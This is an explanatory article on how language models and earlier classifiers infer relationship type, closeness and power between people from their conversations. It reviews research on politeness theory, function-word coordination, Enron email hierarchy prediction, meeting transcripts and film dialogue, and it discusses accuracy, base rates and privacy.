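# How AI systems infer relationships and power between people from their conversations

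## What can be inferred about two people from their words

Relationship inference means concluding from a conversation what two people are to each other when they have not said so. People do this routinely. *A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (Katerenchuk, 2018) gives the example of a job candidate who has to work out which person in a room of strangers is the future manager. The candidate can usually tell from where people sit, how they hold themselves and how they sound. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and can make the same sort of guess from the words in an email thread or chat log alone. The guess can help an assistant strike the right tone in a reply, but an employer, a fraudster or a government agency can also use it to learn something that the two people never chose to disclose.

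In an invented exchange, Moira writes to Colin at 9:40 one evening, "Are you still up? I need the Hartley slides before nine, sorry." Colin answers that he is up, but only for her, and asks whether her mum is out of hospital. Moira replies, "Home since Tuesday and bossing everyone about. I've signed off your Friday, so go and see Alfie's play."

A reader can conclude that Moira and Colin work together, since the slides have a deadline and apparently a client, and that they had met before and know about each other's families. Moira says what she needs and Colin doesn't object. She approves his time off, so she is probably his manager, although a colleague who keeps the rota might write the same words. Alfie is probably Colin's son but could be a nephew. The only trace of the word "boss" in the exchange refers to Moira's mother, which would mislead any program that only searched for that word.

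### Type, familiarity, closeness, power and rank

AI systems can try to infer five different things about two people from their words, and much of the confusion in the research comes from conflating them. Relationship type is the named category, such as siblings, colleagues, or doctor and patient. Familiarity is whether the two people had met before the conversation. Closeness, which many researchers call intimacy, is how emotionally close they are, whatever their relationship type. Power difference is one person's greater ability to direct, reward, punish or refuse the other. Hierarchy is a formal ranking, such as manager over employee, and is only one source of power difference.

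Moira is both Colin's close friend and his manager, so a test that allows only one label per pair will mark a correct answer wrong. Moira has the higher formal rank, but if Colin is the only person who can finish the slides by nine, he also has some power over her that evening, which an organisation chart wouldn't show.

Two people can also know each other well without being close. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, describes an experiment by Slugoski and Turnbull whose participants read about two art teachers. The teachers had taught a painting course together for ten years and knew each other very well, but they couldn't stand each other, and each was trying to get the other fired. Linguists tend to call both familiarity and closeness "distance", and Spencer-Oatey found at least six meanings of that word in the literature: social similarity, frequency of contact,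 length of acquaintance, how well people know each other, like-mindedness, and liking. As a result, some of the studies she reviewed counted friends as close while others put them in the middle of the scale, so two tests of "closeness" may not measure the same thing.

"Power" is used a little more consistently, though researchers have used it to mean control over another person's behaviour, social rank, the legitimate right to exert influence, and inequality in general. Spencer-Oatey illustrates the difference between rank and the right to exert influence with a student adviser in a university residence, who may tell a friend to turn the stereo down but doesn't outrank the friend. Her review also includes one study that treated waiters and customers as unequal and another that treated them as equal. She suggests that both could be right, because the waiter has more power if the customer tries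 to leave without paying, and the customer has more if the service is bad.

The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted power by where it comes from. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), a study of film dialogue, uses an extended version of their list and gives an example of each type. Coercive power rests on punishment (a manager threatens to fire someone), reward power on benefits (the manager offers a bonus), and legitimate power on an accepted position (a police officer enforces the law, a mother makes rules for her children). Expert power comes from knowledge, as with a doctor, and referent power from admiration or loyalty. Raven later added informational power, which comes from controlling access to information. When Moira signs off on Colin's Friday, she uses legitimate power, and perhaps a little reward power.

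### The cues

A cue is a feature of the conversation that is evidence about the relationship. The most direct cues are address terms, the words people use for the person they are speaking to, such as a first name, a title or "Mum". Who uses which form matters as much as the form itself. If one person writes "Dr Osei" and is called "Ben" in return, the difference suggests unequal standing. Two people who both use first names might be anything from new colleagues to spouses. Speakers of French, German and Italian make a similar choice between pronouns, which Roger Brown and Albert Gilman's classic study linked to power and to solidarity, meaning a sense of like-mindedness.

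Korean and Japanese grammar requires honorifics, which are words or verb endings that mark respect or rank, so almost every sentence indicates how the speaker sees the relationship. This should make relationships easier to infer, but the choice of form depends on age, rank and setting together, and language models have made mistakes with Korean terms of address in tests on film dialogue.

Other cues are less direct. One is shared knowledge, as when Colin does not need to ask who Alfie is. Another is topic, since people discuss blood pressure with doctors and with their mothers, but seldom with a client. A third is who directs and who complies, including who sets the deadline, who asks permission, and who can leave a question unanswered. Even function words can be a cue, because people with less power tend to echo the wording of people with more. Politeness has the most developed theory of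 any of these cues, and that theory also explains why politeness is misleading.

### Why one polite sentence fits many relationships

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, start from the idea that a request presses on the other person's "face", meaning roughly the wish to be left free and to be well thought of. The more a request presses, the more politeness a speaker will wrap around it. They put the weight of a request as a sum:

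W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition in their culture. Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity* illustrates R with loans. Asking to borrow a pen for a minute takes less politeness than asking to borrow a book for a week, and asking to borrow a car takes much more than either.

Brown and Levinson gave no numbers. Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, supplied some in order to test the formula, scoring D and P from 0 to 3 and R from 1 to 3, so that W runs from 1 to 9. On her scale a deferential request, something like "You couldn't possibly send me that tonight, could you?", has a weight of 6. The trouble for anyone reasoning backwards from the sentence is that many situations add up to 6:

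| Who asks whom | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks a stranger of equal standing for a large favour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| An employee asks a senior manager she barely knows for something small | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| An employee asks a manager who is also a close friend for a large favour | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Of the 48 possible combinations on these scales, nine give a weight of 6. Knowing what the speaker is asking for helps, because that fixes R. But even if the favour is plainly large, four combinations remain, ranging from strangers with no power over each other to close friends of very unequal power, so the sum alone cannot separate distance from power. Moira's "sorry" is not evidence of either one. She outranks Colin and is close to him, and she apologises because it is twenty to ten at night.

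The formula also roughly predicts how polite people will be. Hoebe scored the characters in three radio plays by Tom Stoppard, scene by scene, and compared the politeness the formula predicts with the politeness of their actual lines. The two correlated at 0.85. However, she had first multiplied both figures by the number of utterances each character spoke, which raises the correlation however good or bad the formula is. In scenes where a character spoke fewer than ten utterances, prediction and observation differed significantly, and many chats are about that short. In longer scenes she found no significant difference, though the group with the longest scenes had only 11 cases. The wrong predictions included those for a taxi driver, who was blunt with everybody, and a servant girl, who married the son of the household but kept speaking deferentially, so her words still reflected the rank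 she had formally left.

Two further objections to the theory matter for inference. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that speaker and listener may judge distance, power and imposition differently, and that indirect wording can then hide what the speaker wants. An outside reader has to judge the same things with less information than either of them. Grainger, in *We're Not In A Club Now*, observes that the theory treats power and distance as background variables that determine the wording. People also use wording to change the relationship. An employee who starts calling the director by her first name may already be her friend or may be trying to become one.

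### Base rates

Since no cue settles the matter, inference has to be a question of probability. It starts from a base rate, which is how common a relationship is among the pairs under examination before anyone has read a word. Each cue then raises or lowers the odds:

odds after the cue = odds before × (how often the cue appears if the guess is true ÷ how often it appears if the guess is false)

Suppose the cue is a bare order with a deadline, "Send me the figures by six", and the guess is that the sender is the recipient's manager. To use invented percentages, suppose 30% of managers send their staff such a message in a given week, and 10% of other people send one to whoever they are writing to. The cue is then three times as likely if the guess is true as if it is false.

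The chance that an order came from a manager depends on the setting as well as the wording. In a hypothetical office, the sender is the recipient's manager in 250 of every 1,000 pairs. If 75 of those managers and 75 of the other 750 senders send a bare order, the chance that the order came from a manager is 50%, up from 25% before reading it. In family group chats, the sender might also be the recipient's manager in perhaps 10 of every 1,000 pairs, for instance because they work in a family shop. If three of those managers and 99 of the other 990 relatives send the same order, the chance that it came from a manager is only about 3%. It more likely came from a relative with some other reason to give orders, such as a sister doing the family's tax return.

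Even this overstates the cue's value as evidence, because the 10% figure also varies. Close relatives often skip politeness because they are close, as the formula predicts when D is near zero. If 40% of relatives send bare orders, the chance that the sender is a manager falls below 1%, and the bluntness becomes mild evidence against that guess.

Several cues together can be stronger evidence than one. If the office sender also approves the recipient's leave, and managers are nine times as likely as others to do that, the chance that the sender is a manager rises from 50% to 90%. In the family chat, the same two cues raise the chance to only about 21%. But multiplying like this assumes that the cues are independent. Someone who writes "Dear Professor" will probably also write "I would be most grateful", so treating these as two pieces of evidence largely counts the same evidence twice.

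A cue that nearly everyone uses is almost no evidence about a particular speaker, even if it looks telling to an outsider. In the Egyptian film scenes that Atif and colleagues studied, language models assigned characters a religion based on common phrases such as *inshallah* ("God willing"), where human annotators often left the answer blank for lack of evidence. Models could make the same mistake when they infer a relationship from "mate", "dear" or "boss".

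### Relationships as hidden causes

How much a cue should count also depends on what else could have produced it. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, modelled how people account for this. In inverse planning, an observer assumes that people choose actions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and reasons backwards from an action to what made it worthwhile. Earlier models of this kind included what people want and how much effort an action takes. Chen and colleagues added the relationship as a hidden cause that makes some actions more comfortable than others.

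Their leading example is a pair at a food truck who share one burrito, taking bites in turn. Onlookers will guess that the two are a couple or close friends. If there was no knife to be had and both were starving, the guess weakens, because hunger and the missing knife already explain the bites. In the model, the value of an action is its reward minus effort minus discomfort, with

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

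where I is the intimacy of the relationship from 0 to 1, risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other, and γ sets how quickly intimacy takes the discomfort away. With γ at 1 and a risk of 0.8, biting the same burrito costs near-strangers (I = 0.2) 0.64 and a couple (I = 0.9) only 0.08. A language model, Llama 3.3, proposed what else the pair might have done and rated each option for risk, effort and how well it satisfied the goal. The probabilistic part then worked out which degree of intimacy would best account for the choice.

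Chen and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. In the experiments that asked about relationships, participants rated a pair from "maximally formal" to "maximally intimate" before and after learning what the pair did. Sharing bites of food moved the ratings towards intimacy, but less so when the characters badly wanted the food or a knife was far away. For food sharing, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.987 with the average shift, close to the maximum of 0.997 set by the consistency of participants' answers. A simpler model that treated sharing as a direct sign of intimacy predicted the direction of the shift, but not how it varied with hunger or the distance to a knife. The pattern also held for acts that consist mostly of talk, such as confiding the details of a breakup or comparing salaries, which makes the study relevant to conversations.

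However, the study examined how people reason about fictional characters, so their judgments couldn't be checked against a real relationship. Averaging over participants also hides how much individuals disagreed. The model starts with every degree of intimacy equally likely, which isolates the effect of the evidence but ignores base rates. It also covers only how formal or intimate a relationship is; Chen and colleagues leave differences of rank to later work. Still, the same reasoning applies to Moira and Colin. Her order is weak evidence of power, because the deadline explains it. His question about her mother is better evidence of closeness, because he didn't need to ask it to get the slides done.

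### Stated facts and new ones

If Colin tells his sister "my boss wants slides by nine", a program that records that Colin has a boss is extracting a stated fact rather than inferring one. Extraction can fail, since people call friends "bro" and joke about their "boss" at home, but anyone can check the result against the sentence it came from. An inferred relationship is harder to check because it rests on a balance of cues rather than one sentence. Many real cases lie between the two, such as a message that begins "Hi Mum", which practically states the relationship. A test whose transcripts are full of "Mum" and "my boss" therefore measures extraction more than inference, and high scores on it are little evidence of how well a program would handle conversations where nobody uses such words.

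The distinction matters for privacy as well, because an inference creates a piece of information that nobody sent. Contextual integrity, the theory of the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, gives a way to judge it. As Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets it out, privacy does not mean secrecy. It means that personal information flows according to the legitimate norms of the social setting it belongs to, such as friendship, health care or work. Describing a flow takes five parameters:

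- the data subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender, who passes it on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which it flows, for instance in confidence or because the law demands it.

When Moira tells Colin that her mother is home from hospital, the mother is the data subject, Moira is the sender, Colin is the recipient, health is the information type, and the transmission principle is something like confidence between friends. Changing one of these values can change whether it is appropriate to share the information. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) builds test cases in which a coworker knows about someone's chronic illness and the person asking about it is a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. In a scenario from *A Generative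 Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), a student who is owed a refund may properly give bank details to the billing office, but not to a fellow student who asks for them.

Suppose an employer's software reads the thread and reports to the personnel department that Moira and Colin are close friends. This inference can breach a norm because the type of information and the recipient are both new, and neither friend was the sender. Nissenbaum raises the general problem that rules suited to raw data may not suit what someone can infer from it. Under the theory, inferring relationships can also be necessary for following a norm, since nobody can tell whether a recipient is appropriate without knowing the recipient's relationship to the person the data is about.

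Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, argue against the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", which they think leads people to give up on protecting particular kinds of information. They also describe "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complicated concept to fit whatever data they have. Measuring closeness by counting messages would be an example, since two colleagues who want each other fired might also exchange many messages.

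### How tests keep score

How accurate these guesses appear depends on the ground truth, meaning the answers that a test treats as correct. These come either from records, such as an organisation chart, or from human judges who read the conversation. An organisation chart is reliable about hierarchy but doesn't show friendship. Judges can give an opinion on both, but they are guessing from the same cues as the model.

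The choice of score also matters. Katerenchuk warns that accuracy, the share of right answers, makes a model look better than it is when one category dominates. If 90 of 100 pairs are colleagues and 10 are relatives, a program that always answers "colleagues" is 90% accurate but has learned nothing. Macro F1 guards against this by scoring each category separately and averaging the scores with equal weight. Each category's score combines precision (the share of pairs given that label that belong in the category) with recall (the share of pairs in the category that get the label). The program that always answers "colleagues" scores about 0.95 on colleagues and 0 on relatives, for a macro F1 of 0.47.

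When human judgments serve as the ground truth, annotator agreement measures how often annotators independently choose the same label, corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Atif and colleagues had two native speakers label each of their French and Egyptian Arabic film scenes. Agreement on whether a relationship was family, social or professional was 0.85 for the French scenes and 0.97 for the Arabic, but agreement on who had more power was only 0.57 and 0.44. In a film about an abusive father, one annotator labelled his conduct as a parent's legitimate authority and the other labelled it as coercion, so a model that matched one annotator would have been wrong according to the other.

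## Power in emails, court hearings and meetings

Researchers don't have to rely on raters' opinions about who has power if they study people whose rank is on record. They can match a company's emails with its organisation chart, and court transcripts show who is the judge and who is the lawyer. The people in these records also had something at stake, such as winning a case, closing a deal or getting an article changed. Several research teams have tested whether software can infer the recorded rank from the conversation. The results range from almost perfect to no better than chance, depending largely on how obvious people's roles are in that setting and how much text the software gets.

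### Echoing small words

Some cues to a speaker's role work only in certain settings, such as a lawyer's "Your honor" in court. In *Echoes of Power*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2012) looked for a cue that would work anywhere. They chose function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but" that people use mostly without thinking. People in conversation tend to pick up each other's use of these words, a tendency researchers call language coordination. They hypothesized that people with less power coordinate more.

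The team sorted 451 function words into eight classes: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers. For each class, they measured how far one person's use of it raises the chance that the other person will use it in the very next reply:

coordination = P(reply contains the class, given that the previous turn did) − P(reply contains the class)

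The second term is how often the replier uses the class when answering that person, whatever the person has just said.

Suppose Priya replies to Tom 100 times. In 60 of those exchanges, Tom uses an article ("a", "an" or "the"), and 45 of Priya's 60 replies also contain one, which is 75%. In the other 40, Tom uses no article, and 20 of Priya's replies contain one. Her overall rate is therefore 65%, and her coordination towards Tom is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. If Tom uses an article in 80% of his replies to Priya whether or not she has just used one, his coordination towards her is zero. The measure only tracks whether one person's words follow the other's, so it doesn't matter that Tom uses more articles than Priya. Under the hypothesis, the imbalance in coordination is a sign that Priya has less power than Tom.

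Multiplying the share of Tom's turns without an article by the difference between Priya's two rates gives the same result: 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.10. If Tom had used an article in every turn, that share would be zero, and so would Priya's coordination, whatever she wrote, because there would be no turns without an article to compare with. Almost any long message contains an article, so the measure needs many exchanges, preferably short ones.

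### Status and dependence

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues applied the measure to 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors on the public "talk" pages where they discuss changes to articles, and to 50,389 exchanges between justices and lawyers in 204 US Supreme Court cases. Wikipedia's editors elect some fellow editors as administrators, or admins, who can delete pages and block other users.

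Editors coordinated more towards admins than towards other editors, as the hypothesis predicted. But admins also coordinated more towards other people than ordinary editors did, contrary to the prediction. Because election dates are on record, the team could compare the same people before and after promotion. Future admins already coordinated more than other editors before they were promoted. In the debates over their own candidacies, candidates who won coordinated more than those who lost. After promotion they coordinated less than they had before, and other people coordinated more towards them. The largest change came in the second month.

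Both power and personality therefore affect coordination. Someone who often echoes other people may have low rank, or may be a sociable person whom others like to promote. The Wikipedia team could separate the two only because they had years of dated messages to compare, which someone reading a single conversation doesn't have.

In the Supreme Court hearings, lawyers coordinated more towards justices than justices did towards lawyers, and more towards the Chief Justice than towards the other justices.

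The court data also made it possible to study dependence, the power one person has because another needs something from them. A lawyer most needs to persuade the justices who are inclined to vote against the lawyer's side. Lawyers coordinated more towards justices who later voted against them than towards those who voted for them, and the unfavourable justices coordinated less towards the lawyers than the favourable ones did. Rank can't explain the difference, because every justice outranks the lawyers. Dependence might not fully explain it, though, since a hostile question may force a lawyer to stay closer to its wording. A similar pattern appeared on Wikipedia, where people debating a candidate coordinated more with those who had voted the other way.

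The team also found that female lawyers coordinated more towards justices than male lawyers did, while justices coordinated more towards male lawyers than towards female lawyers. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a difference in status between men and women or a difference in how they tend to talk. A program that treats coordination as a sign of low power would assume the difference was one of status.

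### From averages to individual pairs

A difference can be clear on average across thousands of exchanges and still be weak evidence about two particular people. To see how weak, the team trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to say which of two people had the higher status. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave it three kinds of information in turn and tested it both in the setting where it had learned and in the other one:

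| Information used | Wikipedia only | Court only | Trained on court, tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates more | 57.7% | 70.4% | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| How often each person uses each class, and length of turns | 59.2% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| All words | 51.4% | 99.5% | 45.2% | 40.1% |

With all the words available, the classifier was almost perfect in court, because phrases like "Your honor" make the speaker's role almost explicit. Using such phrases is closer to extracting a stated fact than to inferring one, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 50% when it was applied to Wikipedia. Coordination was the only information that gave better than chance results both within each setting and when the classifier was trained on one and tested on the other. However, an accuracy of 57.1% means the odds of a correct answer are only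 about 4 to 3.

In an informal trial, two people who knew Wikipedia well judged status correctly about 70% of the time from exchanges on its talk pages. The exchanges must contain other cues to status that the coordination measure misses.

Coordination depends only on function words, so a system can measure it in a transcript stripped of every name, topic and other content word. This matters for privacy because redacting what people discussed may leave some evidence of who had power over whom.

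### One email thread at Enron

Most research on rank in office email uses messages from Enron, the US energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the mailboxes of about 145 employees while investigating the company. Katerenchuk says the archive is popular because it contains real exchanges between people whose job titles define their place in the hierarchy.

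Bramsen, Patel and colleagues (2011), in *Extracting Social Power Relationships from Natural Language*, treated the problem as text classification. They used statistical methods to find vocabulary and grammar typical of people writing to someone above or below them. Their approach pools all the messages between two people, which provides plenty of text but suits only pairs who write to each other often. It also ignores what each message was replying to.

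Prabhakaran and Rambow (2014), in *Predicting Power Relations between Participants in Written Dialog from a Single Thread*, set a harder task. Given one email thread and two people who exchanged at least one message in it, a program must predict which of them is the superior. The Enron threads averaged about three messages. A superior is anyone above the other person in the same line of command, not only their direct manager.

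In an example from *Social Power in Interactions* (Prabhakaran, 2015), Kim writes to Sara about a contract with the City of Glendale and asks her two questions. Sara answers neither and asks Kim for the name of the city's bond counsel, an outside lawyer. Kim sends the details of a different lawyer, and Sara replies, "I need the city's bond counsel." Kim asks why, then promises to work on it and passes the request to the city. Prabhakaran concludes that Sara probably has power over Kim. But Kim refers to Sara as "our attorney", so Sara may be giving orders because she knows what the contract requires. That would be expert power, which doesn't require a higher rank.

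Besides words and grammar, the program in the thesis used several kinds of information about the thread:

- who wrote first and last, and how much each person wrote;
- how many people each message went to, and how many replied;
- how many sentences were requests for action, requests for information, statements or routine phrases such as greetings;
- how often each person made an "overt display of power", meaning a sentence that limits how the recipient can respond.

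"Please give me your views ASAP" is an overt display of power, but a request that adds "if you have the time" is not. Overt displays are rare. One annotator found 86 among 1,734 sentences and similar units in 122 threads. A second annotator labelled part of the same material, and the two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67.

Superiors and subordinates behaved differently on average. Superiors started 56% of their exchanges and subordinates 45%. Superiors wrote shorter messages, averaging 121 words against 141, and addressed about twice as many recipients. About 4% of their sentences were requests for action, compared with 2% for subordinates, and they made overt displays of power twice as often. But more of the superiors' requests went without a written reply. Prabhakaran suggests that the recipients did what was asked instead of writing back, as when an employee told to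 come to the manager's office goes there without answering the email.

The way people state facts also differs with rank. Prabhakaran, Ganeshkumar and Rambow (2018), in *Author Commitment and Social Power*, used software to sort statements in Enron emails by how firmly the writer committed to them. Relative to the length of their messages, subordinates made 48% more tentative statements than superiors did, such as "John may submit the report." They also made 65% more statements attributed to somebody else, such as "Sara says John will submit the report." One reason may be that passing on what other people think is part of a subordinate's job. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they stated things firmly.

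### How accurate the Enron program was

The best version of Prabhakaran's program correctly identified the superior 72.9% of the time on threads that were new to it. Using only words and grammar, the program was right 68.2% of the time. Always choosing whoever wrote first would have been right 52.5% of the time in the data used to develop the program.

The program still reached 62.7% using only records of who wrote to whom, how many people received each message, who replied and how long the messages were. An email service that can't read its users' messages could still have much of this information.

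Superiors and subordinates differed in how much they wrote, but leaving out all measures of quantity raised accuracy on the development data from 68.6% to 72.3%. Prabhakaran also replaced participants' names with "Bob", because the program might otherwise learn which names belonged to bosses, which would raise its score on Enron's emails but not help at other companies. Leaving the names in had improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so memorised names explain little of the result.

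The same cue can mean different things depending on who uses it. Prabhakaran and Rambow (2017), in *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power*, worked out the gender of about 23,000 people in the archive, mostly from their first names. Male managers made significantly more overt displays of power towards subordinates than female managers did. A program that relies on direct orders would therefore be more likely to miss a woman's authority than a man's. Adding information about gender raised accuracy from 68.9% to 70.2%. One person's style may also vary between relationships. Prabhakaran and Rambow cite earlier research on a woman who softened her instructions at work but was openly authoritative with her daughter at home.

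### Pairs already known to be unequal

These accuracy figures apply only to pairs in which one person was known to outrank the other. The Enron threads contain 355,797 pairs of people who exchanged messages, counted separately in each thread, and the task uses 15,048 of them, or about 4%. The rest include pairs who were peers or worked in separate branches of the company, and pairs with at least one person missing from the reconstructed organisation chart, which covers 1,518 of the roughly 25,000 employees in the archive. The Wikipedia and Supreme Court predictions also involve only pairs of different status.

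In such a test, a program only has to pick which of two people is the superior. It never has to determine whether there is a hierarchy between them, although someone reading an unfamiliar conversation often needs to know that first.

Suppose an office has 1,000 pairs of people who email each other, and in 250 of them one person outranks the other. A program with the Enron program's 72.9% accuracy would name a superior in all 1,000 pairs. It would be right about 182 of the 250 unequal pairs and wrong about the other 68, and it would also name a superior in the 750 pairs that don't have one. Only about 18% of its answers would be correct.

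Adding "neither" as an answer would help, but the program would then have to tell peers from unequal pairs, and the accuracy figures don't measure how well it could do that. The problem could affect users of gSPIN, a browser extension Prabhakaran built to run the program on their Gmail threads. The classifier he describes had been trained only to tell superiors from subordinates, so it would presumably label one of two friends planning a holiday as the other's superior.

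### Six turns between a professor and a student

The studies of email and court hearings used classifiers trained on many labelled examples. A large language model can attempt the same task without special training. *Identifying Power Relations in Conversations using Multi-Agent Social Reasoning* (Wu, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) tested one on transcripts from the ICSI Meeting Corpus, a collection of real academic meetings attended by students, postdoctoral researchers and professors. Each of the 151 test items was an excerpt in which a professor and a student took six alternating turns, and the correct answer was always the professor.

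The simplest approach was to show GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, the excerpt and ask which speaker had more power. Wu and colleagues also designed a longer procedure that makes the model argue both sides before anything decides between them:

1. The model summarises each speaker's behaviour under four headings: style, content, coordination and engagement. "Coordination" here means how people manage turns and topics, not how they echo function words.
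2. Using the summaries, it writes three reasons under each heading why speaker A has more power, and three why speaker B does. That makes 12 reasons for each.
3. It writes a rebuttal to every reason, using the original excerpt.
4. It judges whether each reason and rebuttal is a good argument and whether the excerpt supports it. The probabilities it gives to "yes" produce a score between 0 and 1. It also rates how similar the reasons for opposite speakers are, and how far the reasons for the same speaker contradict each other.
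5. A separate algorithm puts all these scores into a factor graph, a network of statements and the rules that connect them, and looks for the most consistent combination. Only one speaker can have the power, for instance, and a reason and its rebuttal can't both be valid. A reason that applies equally well to both speakers counts for less.

The last step weighs the reasons and rebuttals outside the language model. This seemed necessary because the model's accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues put them all into an ordinary prompt.

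The model had little evidence to work with. In one excerpt, two people discuss separating spoken digits from the rest of a recording, mostly in half-finished sentences. The model's case for speaker A was that A was more concise and direct, and its case for speaker B was that B showed more technical expertise. Either description would fit a professor or a capable student. Under the heading of coordination, 44.5% of the model's reasons closely resembled a reason it had given for the other speaker.

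Wu and colleagues compared the model with people and with BERT, an older and smaller language model that they trained on labelled examples:

| Who or what judged the excerpts | Accuracy | Correct out of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 46.3% | 70 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, asked directly | 49.0% | 74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, given reasons and rebuttals in the prompt | 44.3% | 67 |
| The full five-step procedure | 54.3% | 82 |
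| BERT, trained on Supreme Court exchanges | 51.7% | 78 |
| BERT, trained on other excerpts from the meetings | 55.0% | 83 |

With only 151 items, guessing would give a score between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 151, or about 4.1 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points. Every score in the table is inside that range, so none is clearly different from chance.

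The five-step procedure's reported 8-point lead over people amounts to a difference of 12 excerpts. Wu and colleagues ran two significance tests on that difference and got p-values of 0.062 and 0.059, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. They call for larger datasets and advise against using the method outside research.

The human judges were six PhD students, who presumably know how professors talk. Two of them read each excerpt, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 63% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had guessed at random between the speakers. They were probably noticing some of the same cues, but those cues did not reliably identify the professor. The judges may have correctly picked out whoever was leading that part of the discussion, but an answer counted as correct only if it named the person with the senior job.

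GPT-3.5-Turbo was already old in 2025 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so its score is a poor guide to what they could do. A better model might notice things that both GPT-3.5-Turbo and the judges missed. But six turns about spoken digits may contain no evidence of rank for any model to find.

### Whole meetings

Rank may be easier to see over a whole meeting. *Act2P* (Zhang and Wang, 2025) used a version of the ICSI transcripts in which people had labelled the purpose of every utterance, such as asking a question or taking the floor. The meetings average more than 1,400 utterances each. In its system, the language model DeepSeek-V3 assigns the labels, and an algorithm called PowerRank then turns them into a running score for each speaker.

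PowerRank is an adaptation of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them. Most types of utterance it counts move some power from one person to another, and two only add to the speaker's own. When somebody takes the floor, power moves to them from the previous speaker. A question does the same, with a smaller weight. An acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" moves power to the person being acknowledged. A speaker with a high score has more power to pass on. The language model adjusts the scores during the conversation.

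Ten of the test meetings included a professor. The professor got the highest score in 90% of them when the system used 12 types of label, and in about 80% when it used 5 or 52 types. This is much better than picking a speaker at random, since one of the meetings had seven speakers. But ten meetings is a very small test, and the 95% confidence interval for the 90% result runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

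It is also unclear whether the score works better than picking the person who talked most. Zhang and Wang had no earlier method to compare it with, and they don't report how often that person was the professor.

A second test in the same study compares the system's ranking of all the speakers with a "true" ranking, which comes from running PowerRank on labels assigned by people, not from the speakers' recorded positions. The test therefore measures whether DeepSeek-V3 labels utterances as people do, but not whether either ranking is right about power. With five types of label, the model agreed with the human annotators on 84.5% of utterances, but with 52 types it agreed on only 45.5%. Qamar, Tong and Huang (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Dialogues?*, also report that language models do poorly at labelling conversations between several people when there are about 50 types to choose from.

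The contrast with the six-turn excerpts is still plausible. A professor may sound like anyone else for a minute but, over an hour, decide what the group talks about and when it moves on. The two studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra text.

### What recorded rank leaves out

If a program detected that Colin had some power over Moira on the night she needed her slides, its answer would be counted as wrong in a test based on the organisation chart. The Supreme Court results suggest that such tests are likely to reject correct answers, because lawyers' language changed with how much they needed a justice's vote, even though every justice outranked them. There is rarely any record of informal power to check against, and two people judging the same film scene often disagree about it.

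Katerenchuk describes studies that measure popularity instead of rank, using points on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, "karma" scores on Reddit, or numbers of followers on Twitter. Having many followers may make a person influential, but it doesn't give them formal authority over anyone. Earlier research on Twitter, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues cite, found only a weak correlation between follower counts and language coordination.

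It is also uncertain how far the results apply elsewhere. The Enron emails come from one American company between 1998 and 2001, and some of the cues to rank in them were probably peculiar to that company. One earlier program had learned to treat the word "termination" as a sign of rank in these emails. After training on Supreme Court exchanges, BERT scored 51.7% on the meeting excerpts, which also suggests that what a program learns in one institution may be of little use in another.

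All of these archives are also in English, and Wu and colleagues say that their judgments rest mainly on interactions in the United States. A program could not learn from these archives how people in a Korean or Japanese office use honorifics.

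## Film dialogue labelled by human judges

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used film scripts in *Are they lovers or friends?* because real conversations between friends, lovers and rivals are mostly private and difficult to label. Organisation charts and court records show rank at work, but there are no similar records of personal relationships. A researcher who obtained thousands of family chats would still have to find out what relationship each pair had.

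Scripts are also convenient because each line has its speaker's name in front of it, the same two characters often meet in several scenes, and a plot summary explains who they are. Atif and colleagues add that films reflect the manners of the culture they come from. Researchers can therefore use them to compare languages, which they can't do with the English archives of emails and hearings.

The drawback of film dialogue is that fictional characters have no relationship outside the story, so somebody has to decide the right answer. Researchers first took it from the plot, and later had people read a scene and judge the relationship from that.

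### Labels taken from the plot

*DDRel* (Jia, Huang and Zhu, 2020) contains 6,300 conversations between 694 pairs of characters in 300 films. One annotator read plot synopses and gave each pair one of 13 relationship types, which took 100 hours. The annotator left more than half of the pairs they considered unlabelled because no single type clearly fitted them. A second person independently labelled 100 pairs, and their labels agreed well with the first annotator's (0.82).

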